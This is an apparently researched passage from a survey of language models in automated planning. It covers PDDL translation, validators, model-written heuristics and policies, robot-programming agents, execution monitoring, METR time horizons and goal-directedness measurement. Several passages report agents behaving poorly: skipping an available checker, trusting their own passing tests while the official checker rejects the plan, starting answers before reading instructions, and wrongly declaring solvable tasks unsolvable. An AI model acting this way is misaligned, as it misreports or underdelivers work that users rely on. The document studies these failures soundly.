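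In *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, Saraiva and Kirste had two open models with about 120 billion parameters build the task file by adding objects, facts and goals through separate commands. A program rejected any command that broke the rules of the domain, such as a goal with the wrong number of objects. On 2,550 tasks in Blocksworld, Logistics and Rovers, 98 to 100% of the files matched the correct version exactly. The requests followed fixed templates, so the models did not have to interpret ambiguous wording.

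Results for small models were less favourable in a larger test. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces NL-PDDL-Bench, which has about 460,000 pairs of English requests and PDDL tasks from 13 domains. Without extra training, the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 in 9.7% of cases wrote files that Fast Downward could solve. Training on examples raised this to 80.1%, and adding up to five rounds of repair based on error messages from the validator and planner raised it to 80.7%.

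These percentages count only the files that a program could read, about 85% of the total after training. The success rate across all requests was therefore about 69% both with and without repairs. By the same calculation, repairs added 2 to 10 percentage points for the three other models tested. Jiang and colleagues also report that 81.2% of all Llama's tasks led to a plan that matched the reference plan. This can't be true if only 69% led to any plan, so they must have calculated at least one of the rates differently from its stated definition.

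A planner can also solve a file that describes the task incorrectly. If the model leaves out half the goal, the task becomes easier to solve and still counts as a success.

### A valid plan for the wrong task

Some translation errors are easy to notice. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the file for a delivery task includes the parcel, the truck and both locations but omits the connection between two places. The truck can't move, so the planner finds no plan, and the model can use that failure to add the missing connection. Errors that make a task easier are more dangerous because the planner still returns a plan, with no sign of the error.

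Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026), in *PDDLCoder*, use a domain that shows the problem well. A robot arm moves coloured rings between coloured pegs. Suppose the red and blue rings are both on the green peg, with blue on top, and the arm is at that peg. Someone asks for the red ring to go on the red peg and for the blue ring to end up where it is now. The model writes this action for picking up a ring:

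```
(:action pick
  :parameters (?ring ?peg)
  :precondition (and (arm-at ?peg) (on-peg ?ring ?peg) (arm-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?ring)
               (not (on-peg ?ring ?peg)) (not (arm-empty))))
```

The action has no precondition requiring that no other ring is on top. Most people would take this for granted, and the English description that Laule and colleagues give the model doesn't mention it. With this file, the planner can pick up the red ring, move to the red peg and put the ring down. VAL accepts the three-action plan, but a real arm couldn't carry it out because the blue ring is in the way.

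A wrong goal causes a different failure. Suppose the model includes the missing rule but omits from the goal that the blue ring must end up on the green peg. The planner produces a plan in which the arm moves the blue ring to the blue peg, returns for the red ring and takes it to the red peg. The arm can carry out this plan, but it leaves the blue ring on the wrong peg.

| PDDL file | Shortest plan | What happens |
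|---|---|---|
| Precondition missing | 3 actions | The arm tries to take the red ring from under the blue one |
| Half the goal missing | 7 actions | The red ring is in the right place, the blue ring is not |
| Correct | 11 actions | Both rings end up where the person wanted them |

The validator can't detect either error if it checks the plan against the same faulty file. A better planner doesn't help, because an optimal planner will always return the three-action plan, which is the shortest when the precondition is missing.

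### How often models get the rules wrong

Missing preconditions are common when the model has to write the domain as well as the task. *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models* (Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu) tested nine models on writing roughly 100 domains from English descriptions. One of its three methods produced the whole domain at once, and the other two built it action by action. After up to three rounds of correction, 87% to 93% of the files were formally valid, depending on the method.

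The contents were much less accurate. Tantakoun and colleagues compared each file with a correct version using the F1 score, which falls when a model adds something wrong or leaves out something right. Average scores out of 100 were 57 to 64 for preconditions and 61 to 70 for effects. Tantakoun and colleagues think preconditions are harder because an English description usually states what an action does but often only implies when the action is possible. The scores may overstate the errors, since a domain can have several correct versions.

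Error messages from a syntax checker can point out a missing bracket or an object of the wrong type, but not a rule that the model never wrote. When Tantakoun and colleagues allowed more rounds of correction, the overall quality of the files went down. In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of the whole approach, saying that most such systems use VAL to check the syntax but rarely look for missing preconditions or unintended effects.

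PDDLCoder, built by Laule and colleagues, tries to find such errors by checking the plan against the original request. The model gets an English description of the domain and the task, and the names of the actions and their main parameters. It writes both PDDL files and can edit them, check their syntax and run Fast Downward, in any order and for up to 50 steps. It can also ask for a review of the plan, in which the language model, in a separate call, reads the request and the plan, but not the PDDL, and looks for steps that seem impossible. The final plan is checked in a simulator with the correct rules, but the system doesn't see the result while it works.

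The test had 106 tasks in four domains. The table shows results with the model DeepSeek v4 Flash, including an adapted version of NL2Plan, an earlier system that translates in a fixed series of steps:

| Method | Solved (of 106) | Elevator | Hanoi | Ring and Peg | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 95 | 90% | 75% | 93% | 94% |
| PDDLCoder without plan review | 73 | 90% | 85% | 40% | 72% |
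| NL2Plan | 48 | 70% | 40% | 33% | 44% |
| Model writes the plan itself | 79 | 90% | 60% | 97% | 56% |

Reviewing the plan made the largest difference in Ring and Peg, the domain from the example. Without the review, only 40% of the plans worked, and most of the failures occurred because the model's rules allowed the arm to take rings from the bottom of a stack. Yet the same model solved 97% of these tasks when it wrote the plans itself. In those plans it evidently followed the rule that an upper ring blocks a lower one, but it often left this rule out of the PDDL.

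The review depends on a language model's judgment, so it gives no guarantee. In Hanoi, the system did slightly worse with the review than without it, although the difference was only two tasks and each method ran once. The approach also needs a capable model. With Llama 4 Scout, PDDLCoder solved none of the 106 tasks, because the model almost never wrote valid PDDL. PDDLCoder's model also read about 70 times as many tokens per task as the model that wrote plans directly.

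### Proposing plans for a validator to check

In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues proposed a different arrangement called LLM-Modulo. The language model receives the task and proposes a complete plan. A validator checks the plan against a PDDL domain and, if it fails, returns the error, for example that the third action was not allowed. The model then tries again until the validator accepts a plan or the attempts run out. Other checkers can evaluate properties such as cost or style, and some of these may be language models.

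Any plan the validator accepts is valid for the domain the validator uses, but the language model may never produce one. In the experiments Kambhampati and colleagues describe, GPT-4 solved 82% of Blocksworld tasks within 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, compared with about a third of such tasks on its own. With feedback, it solved 70% of tasks in Logistics but only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, where its proposals were rarely close to a valid plan.

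How well this works depends on the chance *q* that a proposal is valid. Suppose *q* is the same for every attempt and the attempts are independent. The expected number of attempts, *E*, includes the first one, and with probability 1 − *q* the model has to start again:

*E* = 1 + (1 − *q*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*q*.

| Chance of a valid proposal | Expected attempts | Cost at 14 cents per attempt |
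|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 3 | About 47 cents |
| 0.01 | 100 | $14 |
| One in a million | 1,000,000 | $140,000 |

GPT-5 cost roughly 14 cents per attempt in the tests on large competition tasks. A validator can therefore make a fairly good planner reliable at little cost, but it can't make up for a very poor one.

Longer plans need far more attempts. If a model gets each action right 99% of the time, independently of the others, a correct 100-action plan takes about three attempts on average and a correct 1,000-action plan about 23,000.

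Checking each action as the model writes it would help much more. If the validator caught every mistake immediately and the model replaced only the faulty action, the model would write about 1,010 actions to complete the 1,000-action plan. But a validator can immediately reject only illegal actions. Pushing a Sokoban box into the wrong corner is legal, so the validator wouldn't catch that mistake until later.

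Real attempts are not independent either. GPT-4 solved 35% of the ordinary Blocksworld tasks in one attempt each. If every attempt at every task had an independent 35% chance of success, ten attempts per task would solve nearly 99% of them. But if the model always solved the same 35% and always failed the rest, more attempts would solve no more tasks. The validator's feedback may help with the tasks the model keeps failing by giving it new information, but only if the model can use it.

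The checker also has to be a separate, reliable program. In several systems from 2023 and 2024, the language model itself generated the next states and checked whether they satisfied the goal. These calls were so slow that the designers had to severely restrict the search. Katz and colleagues point out that such systems are neither sound nor complete, and often need far more calls to the model without reliably producing better results.

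### Writing the estimate that guides a search

Katz and colleagues argue that researchers should use a language model to build a planner, rather than use it every time someone needs a plan. The planner is a program, so people can test it, correct it, and run it thousands of times with little computation. When a model writes a single plan, or helps to search for one, none of that work is reused for the next task.

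One way to combine a language model with a planner is to have the model write the heuristic, the part of the planner that estimates the distance to the goal. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, gave models a PDDL domain, two sample tasks, and examples of heuristics for two other domains. Each model wrote 25 heuristics in Python for the new domain. A program tried them all on a set of small practice tasks and kept the one that solved the most. This heuristic then guided the search on 90 new tasks, most of them much larger. In Blocksworld, the largest practice task had 29 blocks and the largest test task had 488.

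A faulty heuristic can't lead to an invalid plan, because the search itself applies the PDDL rules and stops only at a state that satisfies the goal. A faulty heuristic can only waste time by sending the search in the wrong direction.

Pyperplan solved 373 of 720 tasks in eight domains with heuristics written by DeepSeek R1, but only 243 with the FF heuristic. Pyperplan is written in Python and is much slower than Fast Downward, which solved 324 with the best standard heuristic. The best heuristic from a specialised learning method solved 371. The model calls for all the experiments cost about $7 in total.

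*Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) reports similar success on tasks with numerical quantities. Both the heuristics and the task descriptions are Rust programs, and the results often matched those of the best numeric planners.

### Writing a policy for a whole domain

In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) had language models write generalised policies, which are programs that choose the next action from the current state without any search. If a policy chooses an action that isn't allowed, other code replaces it with a random one that is, so any plan that reaches the goal is valid. However, the policy may loop or get stuck and never reach the goal, so the method is sound but not complete.

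Chen and colleagues tested the policies and the planner LAMA on the same 2023 competition tasks that Corrêa and colleagues had used, with the same limits on time and memory but different computers:

| Domain (90 tasks each) | Search with DeepSeek R1's heuristics | Model-written policies | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 66 | 90 | 61 |
| Childsnack | 22 | 11 | 35 |
| Floortile | 4 | 0 | 11 |
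| Miconic | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Rovers | 32 | 12 | 67 |
| Sokoban | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| Spanner | 70 | 90 | 30 |
| Transport | 59 | 90 | 66 |
| **All** | **373** | **383** | **400** |

In these eight domains, LAMA is slightly ahead of both. Chen and colleagues also tested two domains that Pyperplan doesn't support, Ferry and Satellite, and the policies solved all 180 of those tasks. Over all ten domains, the policies solved 563 of 900 tasks and LAMA solved 557. As in the tests of whole plans, the ranking depends on which domains are included.

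The policies solved either every task in a domain or very few. Solving few isn't surprising in Sokoban, which is hard in theory, but Rovers is easy, so there the models failed to find a good method. Chen and colleagues therefore added search. For each domain, they tested the policy alone and a search guided by both the policy and a model-written heuristic on small practice tasks, then used whichever did better. This combination solved 630 tasks.

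A valid plan may still be of poor quality. In Transport, some of the policy's plans had costs about 100 times those of LAMA's plans, partly because the program sometimes chose random actions that undid earlier ones. The search with model-written heuristics produced plans about as good as those of standard planners.

Katz and colleagues argue for using the model when building the planner, and the costs support their argument. DeepSeek R1 wrote 25 heuristics for about 77 cents per domain, while each attempt at writing a whole plan cost a little over one cent. Leaving out the cost of running the search, the heuristics therefore become cheaper after about 60 tasks. For a single task, it is cheaper to ask the model for the plan.

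### Coding agents that write robot programs

The heuristics and policies described so far rely on a correct PDDL domain. In robotics there is often no such description, and the robot has to choose exact movements as well as a sequence of actions. Researchers call this combined problem *task and motion planning*. A robot fetching a cube from the back of a shelf must decide which cubes to move first and how to grasp each one, and check whether its arm will fit.

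Merler, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*, tested whether coding agents could write programs that solve task and motion planning problems. Each agent received a description of the task and access to a simulator, but not the simulator's code, and could run any experiments within a limit of $20 of model use. The researchers then ran the finished program on 100 new cases without a language model. They repeated this process five times in each of 28 simulated environments.

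In 16 of the environments, people had already built a planner by hand. It had one minute per case, like the agents' programs, and could use descriptions of actions and movements that experts had written:

| Method | Success in the 16 environments |
|---|---|
| Hand-built planners | 47% |
| Programs by GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% |
| Programs by Claude Opus 5 | 82% |
| Programs by GPT-6 Astra | 95% |

Across all 28 environments, Opus 5's programs succeeded 74% of the time and Astra's 86%. In environments with a planner and a variable number of objects, Astra's programs took about half a second of computing per case on average, while the planners took 29 seconds.

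Opus 5 succeeded much more often when it could run experiments. Merler and colleagues also had it write programs without tools. It could see the simulator's code and received standard error reports, but it couldn't run its own tests. Those programs succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 84% when Opus 5 had the simulator's code and could also run experiments. In one run without the simulator's code, an agent worked out the geometry of a robot arm by moving a cube and recording where it went, which reduced its prediction error from 39 to 2 millimetres.

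The agents had to work out the exact goal from the description, the simulator's rewards and images, and some got it wrong. In one environment, where the robot has to sort cubes into bins, Astra's programs assigned the cubes by their order in the list of objects, which worked with four cubes but always failed with twenty. When the agent could read the simulator's code, it found the correct rule, and success rose from 43% to 95%. In another environment, one of Opus 5's programs failed every time because the agent never found out which shelf the cubes belonged on.

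Other tests show that models still depend on help from people. *CaP-X* found that 12 models that wrote code to control robots did worse as the researchers took away ready-made building blocks. Giving the models more attempts and better feedback reduced this drop in performance. Merler and colleagues also gave their agents exact information about every object, which a robot with a camera would not have.

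### Where errors remain

Each design protects against different mistakes:

| Design | What is guaranteed | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model translates, planner solves | The plan is valid for the file | The file describes a different task |
| Model proposes, validator checks | Every accepted plan is valid for the domain | The model never finds a valid plan |
| Model writes a heuristic | Every plan is valid, and the search is complete | The search runs out of time |
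| Model writes a policy for a PDDL domain | Every plan that reaches the goal is valid | The program gets stuck or produces very long plans |
| Agent writes a program from experiments | Nothing | The program fails in new cases or pursues the wrong goal |

The designs in the first four rows all depend on a correct formal description. In most tests of the validator, heuristic and policy designs, the researchers supply a PDDL file that is correct by definition, so the scores don't reflect errors in the description. Outside a test, a person or a model has to write the file, and the problem with the rings can recur. The results for heuristics and policies therefore can't be compared directly with PDDLCoder's 89.6%, which does reflect translation errors.

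The errors also differ in how easy they are to notice. When a search runs out of time, the user knows it has failed and can try something else, but a plan for the wrong task looks like a success until someone compares the result with what they wanted. This difference matters most when nobody reviews the plan before an agent carries it out.

Some tasks can't be described in a PDDL file. Katz and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to send payments to all of a user's friends. The number of friends is unknown until the agent looks them up, and the agent may have to contact the payment service to find out whether a payment is possible. Classical PDDL can't express a goal about an unknown number of objects. A policy written as ordinary code can look up the list and loop over it, so Katz and colleagues consider such policies the closest to what real agents need.

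### The model's ability and the system's ability

A hybrid system's success shows what the whole system can do, not what the language model could do alone. Jiang and colleagues combined their trained Llama model, which has 8 billion parameters, with Fast Downward and reported success on 87.3% of the 600 Mystery Blocksworld tasks. The model translated the tasks and Fast Downward searched for the plans, so the result doesn't show that the model itself can plan in a disguised domain.

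Measuring the whole system is still the right way to find out what an agent could accomplish, because a model's weakness at long plans barely limits an agent that can call Fast Downward. But the limits from complexity theory still apply, and none of the systems here came close to solving all the Sokoban tasks in the competition set.

Testing the same model in different roles can also show where it goes wrong. In the Satellite domain, DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 56% of the tasks when it wrote the plans itself and 94% when it wrote PDDL for a planner. It must have had the rules right in most of the tasks it failed when writing plans, so those failures came from choosing the actions or keeping track of them. In Ring and Peg, by contrast, the plans were good but the rules were faulty.

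Model-written policies are harder to classify. A model that writes a program solving all 90 Blocksworld tasks has chosen a method that works for any number of blocks, which is an important part of planning. The computer then carries out the method without making errors about where the blocks are. Like the Towers of Hanoi programs, this suggests that much of models' weakness in long plans comes from errors in carrying out a method, at least in domains where a simple method exists and the model may have read about it.

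### Whether stronger models still need a planner

Some results suggest that external planners will become unnecessary as models improve. In the tests by Laule and colleagues, a model that simply wrote its own plans solved 79 tasks, while the two earlier translation systems solved 48 and 37. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more competition tasks than the planner Scorpion Maidu without any tools. Jiang and colleagues also compared their hybrid with newer models that wrote plans directly:

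| Method | Logistics | Zenotravel | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama 3.1 8B with Fast Downward | 78.0% | 99.0% | 87.3% |
| Claude 4.6 | 56.1% | 97.9% | 60.5% |
| GLM-5 | 23.2% | 75.8% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.3% | 64.2% | 6.2% |

The hybrid did best in all three domains, but its lead was small in two, and it had been specially trained to write PDDL. Some of the plans counted as successes may also have been for wrongly translated tasks. The other models' scores vary so much between domains that general planning ability probably doesn't explain all the differences.

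Katz and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5 comes close to LAMA, but object that the language model does worse when names are disguised and needs vastly more computing power. The first objection is now weaker, because disguising names made little difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The second still holds for any system that has to plan many times in the same domain. Large tasks are also an obstacle for some models. DeepSeek v4 Flash failed on tasks with more than 100 objects when it wrote plans directly, while PDDLCoder solved even the largest task with the same model.

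Even a model that plans well needs a validator. If 99% of its plans are correct, a user still can't tell which ones are wrong without checking them, and an exact check requires a formal description of the task.

The robot experiments suggest that better models could instead replace hand-built planners by writing their own planning code. GPT-6 Astra's programs beat the hand-built planner in 15 of 16 environments. Many of these programs do little or no search and instead use formulas and a few fixed arm positions that the agent worked out in advance. For a small one-off task, writing such a program is hardly worth the effort, and a strong model can write the plan directly.

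## Agents that act step by step, with and without planning tools

A model that is writing a plan can remove a bad step because nothing has happened yet. An agent that acts step by step carries out each step before it chooses the next. It can change course after seeing the result, which may include information missing from the original description. However, it can't undo every action. If it deletes the only copy of a file, it can't get the file back, just as the man in the Spanner planning domain can't go back for a spanner he has walked past.

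### Execution monitoring and replanning

Planning researchers faced this problem as soon as they had a robot, because its actions can fail and people can move things while it works. In 1972, Fikes, Nilsson and Peter Hart described PLANEX, a program that supervised the robot Shakey as it carried out its plans. Comparing what happens with what the plan needs is called *execution monitoring*.

A simple monitor checks the preconditions of the next action, but it can miss a failure. In the six-action plan for three blocks, B is on C after the fourth action. Suppose someone then knocks B onto the table. The rules still allow the last two actions, pick-up(A) and stack(A, B), so the plan finishes without an error and leaves A on B, even though B is no longer on C.

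A better monitor checks every fact that the rest of the plan relies on. It can work these out backwards from the goal. If *a*ᵢ is the *i*-th action and *R*ᵢ is the set of facts needed just before it, then

*R*ᵢ = pre(*a*ᵢ) ∪ (*R*ᵢ₊₁ \ add(*a*ᵢ)),

where the set after the last action is the goal. Each set contains the action's own preconditions and everything needed later that the action doesn't supply. The formula can ignore deletes because no action in a valid plan deletes a fact that the remaining actions still need.

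| Before action | Facts the rest of the plan needs |
|---|---|
| 3. pick-up(B) | Arm empty; A, B and C clear; A and B on the table |
| 5. pick-up(A) | Arm empty; A and B clear; A on the table; B on C |

After the accident, the monitor immediately detects that B is not on C. It then finds the latest point in the plan whose conditions all hold. This is the third action, so the arm picks up B again and continues without replanning. The same check lets the monitor skip the first two actions if someone takes C off A before the arm starts. PLANEX used this method.

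If someone puts a fourth block on B, no point in the plan fits the situation. The system then has to *replan*, which means calling the planner again from the current state, as FF-Replan did whenever its plan failed. Replanning can't help once the goal is unreachable, so a system has to look ahead before any action it can't undo.

Language-model agents monitor and replan informally, as they read the output of each command. Unless their designers add a monitor, no program keeps a list of the facts that the remaining steps rely on. An agent may therefore notice a change in one of those facts only if a command it runs happens to reveal it.

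### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a job has *n* steps, each succeeds with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and one failure ruins the job. The chance of success is then *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, 100 steps all succeed only 37% of the time. If a checker catches and repairs a share *c* of the errors, the chance becomes

(1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))ⁿ.

A checker that repairs nine errors in ten reduces the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the agent then completes 100 steps 90% of the time:

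| Steps | No checker | Repairs 90% of errors | Repairs 99% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

Repairing nine errors in ten lets the agent do jobs about ten times as long at the same success rate.

An agent's errors tend to cluster in particular tasks, so its steps are not independent. Suppose it makes errors in 0.1% of steps in nine tasks out of ten, and in 9.1% of steps in the tenth, perhaps because it misread the request. Its average error rate is 1%, but it completes 100 steps without error in 81% of tasks, compared with 37% if errors were independent.

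Clustering also makes checkers and second attempts less useful. An agent that has misread a request may write tests based on the same misreading, and those tests will pass. A checker that repairs 90% of ordinary slips may therefore repair none of the errors in the tasks that fail.

One error can also cause others. If an agent wrongly notes that a folder has a backup, it may make several decisions that would be sensible only if the backup existed. But many errors do little harm. In the three-block task, an arm that picks up B first needs only two extra actions.

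### Blocksworld one action at a time

*Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a model gains from seeing the result of each action. It introduces PyPDDLEngine, a program that simulates a PDDL task. The model can use it to list the possible actions, carry out one action, see the new state or return to the start.

Göbel and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model they chose to limit costs, on 102 Blocksworld tasks from the planning competition, with a limit of 180 seconds per task. In the direct method, the model wrote a whole plan and a program checked it. If the plan failed, the model started again with no information about what had gone wrong. In the step-by-step method, the model used PyPDDLEngine to take one action at a time and observe the result.

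For comparison, Fast Downward ran with two versions of LAMA's settings, one that stops at the first plan and one that keeps looking for shorter plans until time runs out.

| Method | Solved (of 102) | Ran out of time | Gave up | Average tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward, first plan | 87 (85.3%) | 15 | 0 | – |
| Fast Downward, improving its plan | 87 (85.3%) | 15 | 0 | – |
| Haiku, whole plans | 65 (63.7%) | 37 | 0 | 28,488 |
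| Haiku, step by step | 68 (66.7%) | 28 | 6 | 169,864 |

The step-by-step method solved three more tasks than the direct method and used six times as many tokens. That was about 14.4 million more tokens in total, or 4.8 million for each additional task solved. Each method ran only once per task, so the difference in tasks solved may be due to chance. In one group of ten hard tasks, the step-by-step method solved two and the direct method solved five.

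In six tasks the step-by-step agent stopped early because it judged the task unsolvable. It was wrong every time, since the two-stage policy can build any set of towers. In four of the six, the same model found a valid plan with the direct method.

Göbel and colleagues think the feedback helped so little because it contained no information about progress. PyPDDLEngine confirms that an action was possible, but the model has to work out whether it was useful. A coding agent, by contrast, can run a test whose failure points to the fault. Göbel and colleagues suggest including an estimate of the distance to the goal in the feedback, which would test this explanation.

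The feedback also gave the model no new information, because everything PyPDDLEngine reports about a Blocksworld task follows from the rules and the initial state in the prompt. It can only correct the model's record of where the blocks are. By contrast, a coding agent that runs a test may learn something about the software that it could not have worked out. A study in which some facts are hidden at the start would therefore be fairer to step-by-step agents.

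The time limit may also have hurt the agents, because every action requires a separate call. In one task, the agent took about two of its three minutes to complete a plan of 186 actions. Neither the direct method nor Fast Downward solved that task.

Failures clustered strongly in particular tasks. With the direct method, the model typically needed two attempts on the tasks it solved and made 15 on those it failed. If every attempt at every task had been equally likely to succeed, a typical success would have taken about six attempts. Evidently the model was able to solve some tasks but not others, so more attempts would have helped little.

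Göbel and colleagues suspect that the model recalled solution patterns from its training data. They point out that its plans were often shorter than those of the planner that keeps improving its answer. In one group of tasks, the model's direct plans averaged 78 actions and the planner's averaged 93. But the model could also have written short plans without having seen a similar task, by applying a simple method such as leaving correctly placed blocks alone and building each tower from the bottom.

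### Giving the agent a planner

PyPDDLEngine lets a model simulate actions but does not search for a plan. The results suggest that search would have helped more. Fast Downward, a planner that does search, solved more tasks than either of the model's methods. Between them, those methods solved five of the 15 tasks on which Fast Downward ran out of time. Running Fast Downward first and then both methods would have solved 92 of the 102 tasks, though with up to three times the time limit.

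La Malfa and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini alone and in a system of agents that write PDDL for a planner. On the Towers of Hanoi, the system succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 73% for the model alone. Both failed on constraint satisfaction problems.

Security testing is closer to real agent work because the agent starts without knowing what it will find. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) compares the designs of ten systems that look for weaknesses in computer networks with their owners' permission. In eight, a language model does the planning, often with a tree or graph to organise the work. The other two use classical planning to choose the steps. One of these is the paper's own system, CheckMate, in which language-model agents help carry out the steps and a language model interprets the results.

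The paper argues that in long sequences, language models skip steps or attempt impossible ones, while a classical planner tracks what each step depends on. But when a test reveals something new about the network, the language model has to turn it into a correct fact before the planner can use it. An error there can lead to a faulty plan, as the missing precondition did in the rings example.

### Scheduling satellites

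*AstroReason-Bench*, which Wang, Chen and colleagues released in January 2026, tests agents on planning for space missions, such as scheduling Earth observations and communication with ground stations. Agents did far worse than specialised solvers. In October the same researchers published a revised version, *AstroAgentBench* (2026), in which the strongest agents approached or beat the reference solvers on several of seven types of task. The benchmark changed between versions, so comparing the two results does not show how much agents improved on the same tasks.

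The October test ran five agents on 35 cases. In each case, the agent had to submit a plan. An external program checked the plan's timing, geometry and use of resources, then scored its value to the mission. The most successful agents wrote their own solvers during the run and used the checker to correct them.

In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to design satellite orbits that would pass over certain places often enough. The checker rejected its plan because a satellite would have to point its camera 30.041 degrees away from straight down, and the limit was 30. The error showed that the agent's orbit calculation differed slightly from the checker's. The agent switched to a more exact calculation and produced a valid plan with ten satellites.

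Another run failed because the agent relied on its own test. It had to schedule pairs of photographs for three-dimensional images, and it wrote both a scheduler and a test for the schedule. The test found no problems, but the official checker rejected the plan. Wang and colleagues report that 12.6% of all runs ended with an invalid plan and another 9.1% with a valid plan that scored zero. In 22.3% of runs, the agent started writing its answer before it read the main instructions.

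Agents don't always use an available checker. In the five types of task for which Wang and colleagues list the number of checks, the agent with Claude Opus 4.6 did not run the checker in 12 of 25 cases, and the agent with MiniMax M2.7 did not run it in 8. The other three agents used it in every case. In the reliability formula, an agent that never runs its checker has a *c* of zero, however good the checker is.

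Wang and colleagues also gave two of the agents written procedures for particular tasks, which work somewhat like higher-level actions. With these procedures, an agent using DeepSeek V4 Pro made much better plans for photographing whole regions. Its plans for placing relay satellites improved only slightly, because the positions, routes and schedule must all fit together before such a plan has any value. Notes from earlier runs also helped, especially with photographing regions.

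The comparison with solvers is limited because each type of task had only five cases and the reference solvers do not guarantee the best plan. An agent may beat them because it adapts its method to each case, while theirs is fixed in advance.

### How long a task agents can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests agents on a wider range of work, most of it in software. Its main measure is the *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which an agent should succeed half the time, with length measured by how long human experts take. The 80% horizon is the length at which the agent should succeed 80% of the time.

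In March 2025 the best 50% horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which would make it ten times as long after a year.

If errors were independent and equally likely in every hour of work, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would mean a fatal error in about 2.5% of hours, and an agent would complete an eight-hour job 81% of the time. But an hour of human work is not always equally hard for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes 228 tasks and 26 models and finds that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much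 easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. METR treats the average time of the people who completed a task as exact, even if only a few people tried it. In a LessWrong analysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in these times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For the new figure, that would mean a range of about 12 to 62 hours.

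It is also uncertain how well the horizons apply to other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledged that all of METR's original tasks involved software or research, and that AI ability varies greatly between kinds of task. Some of the November tests required judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

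Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data from inside AI companies. At 80% success, time horizons estimated from METR's trend were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The estimates were converted from scores on a general index of benchmarks, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a gap this large is a good reason not to read 27 hours as the length of an ordinary office job that an agent can do alone.

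### Do planning scores predict success on long tasks?

No published study appears to compare the same models on PDDL tasks and on METR's long tasks. Scores on both have risen quickly since 2024, but so have scores on most other tests, so the shared rise is weak evidence about whether planning ability causes success on long tasks.

A model can do software jobs that take a person most of an hour and still be very poor at some formal planning tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in METR's tests in early 2025. In the tests by Goebel and Zips, it solved only 2 of 33 tasks about mixing drinks and tidying a house, while Fast Downward solved 31.

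The difference makes sense if software work gives an agent more chances to recover from mistakes. The agent can run its program, read the error and try again, and it can usually restore an earlier version of a file. METR attributed the growth of time horizons up to early 2025 mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes. Reliability also helps on whole-plan tests, but there a model cannot respond to the results of its actions.

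A high planning score may also be weak evidence of how well an agent will handle long tasks. Several agents in the satellite tests misunderstood what they had to submit and failed before they had properly begun searching for a plan. A test that supplies a ready-made PDDL file can't detect this weakness. Planning scores are more likely to predict success in work where the rules are known, the steps interfere strongly with one another and there are few chances to undo a mistake.

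Researchers could test this by comparing models released within a few months of each other on both kinds of task, while controlling for general ability. They could also give the same agent a set of long jobs with and without a planner. The planner should raise the agent's success rate if the agent fails mainly because it puts actions in the wrong order, but should make little difference if it fails because it overlooks facts or misjudges what the user wants.

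## What planning tools change in estimates of goal-directed behaviour and risk

An agent that can plan well may still act on a poor plan. It may skip a check it could have run, or stop when half the job is done. To predict what an agent will do, an assessor has to know how well it can plan and how fully it uses that ability for the goal it was given. Adding a planner raises the ability but may not change how fully the agent uses it. This complicates measurements of goal-directed behaviour and the arguments about risk based on them.

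### Measuring how fully a model uses its abilities

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define *goal-directedness* as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Earlier researchers often equated it with success at the task, which makes a weak model that does its best look the same as a strong one that doesn't. Everitt and colleagues instead compare each model with the best result its own abilities allow:

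goal-directedness = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*C* − *R*₀)

Here *R* is the model's average score, *R*₀ is the average score of random play, and *C* is the ceiling, the score the model would get if it used its abilities fully. A result of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, and 0 means it did no better than random play. A model with poor abilities can still reach 1. A result above 1 means the researchers underestimated the ceiling.

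Nobody can directly observe how well a model could do on a task at its best, so Everitt and colleagues split each task into parts and tested the model on each part alone. They then used a simulation to estimate how well the model would do on the whole task if it did each part as well as it had in isolation.

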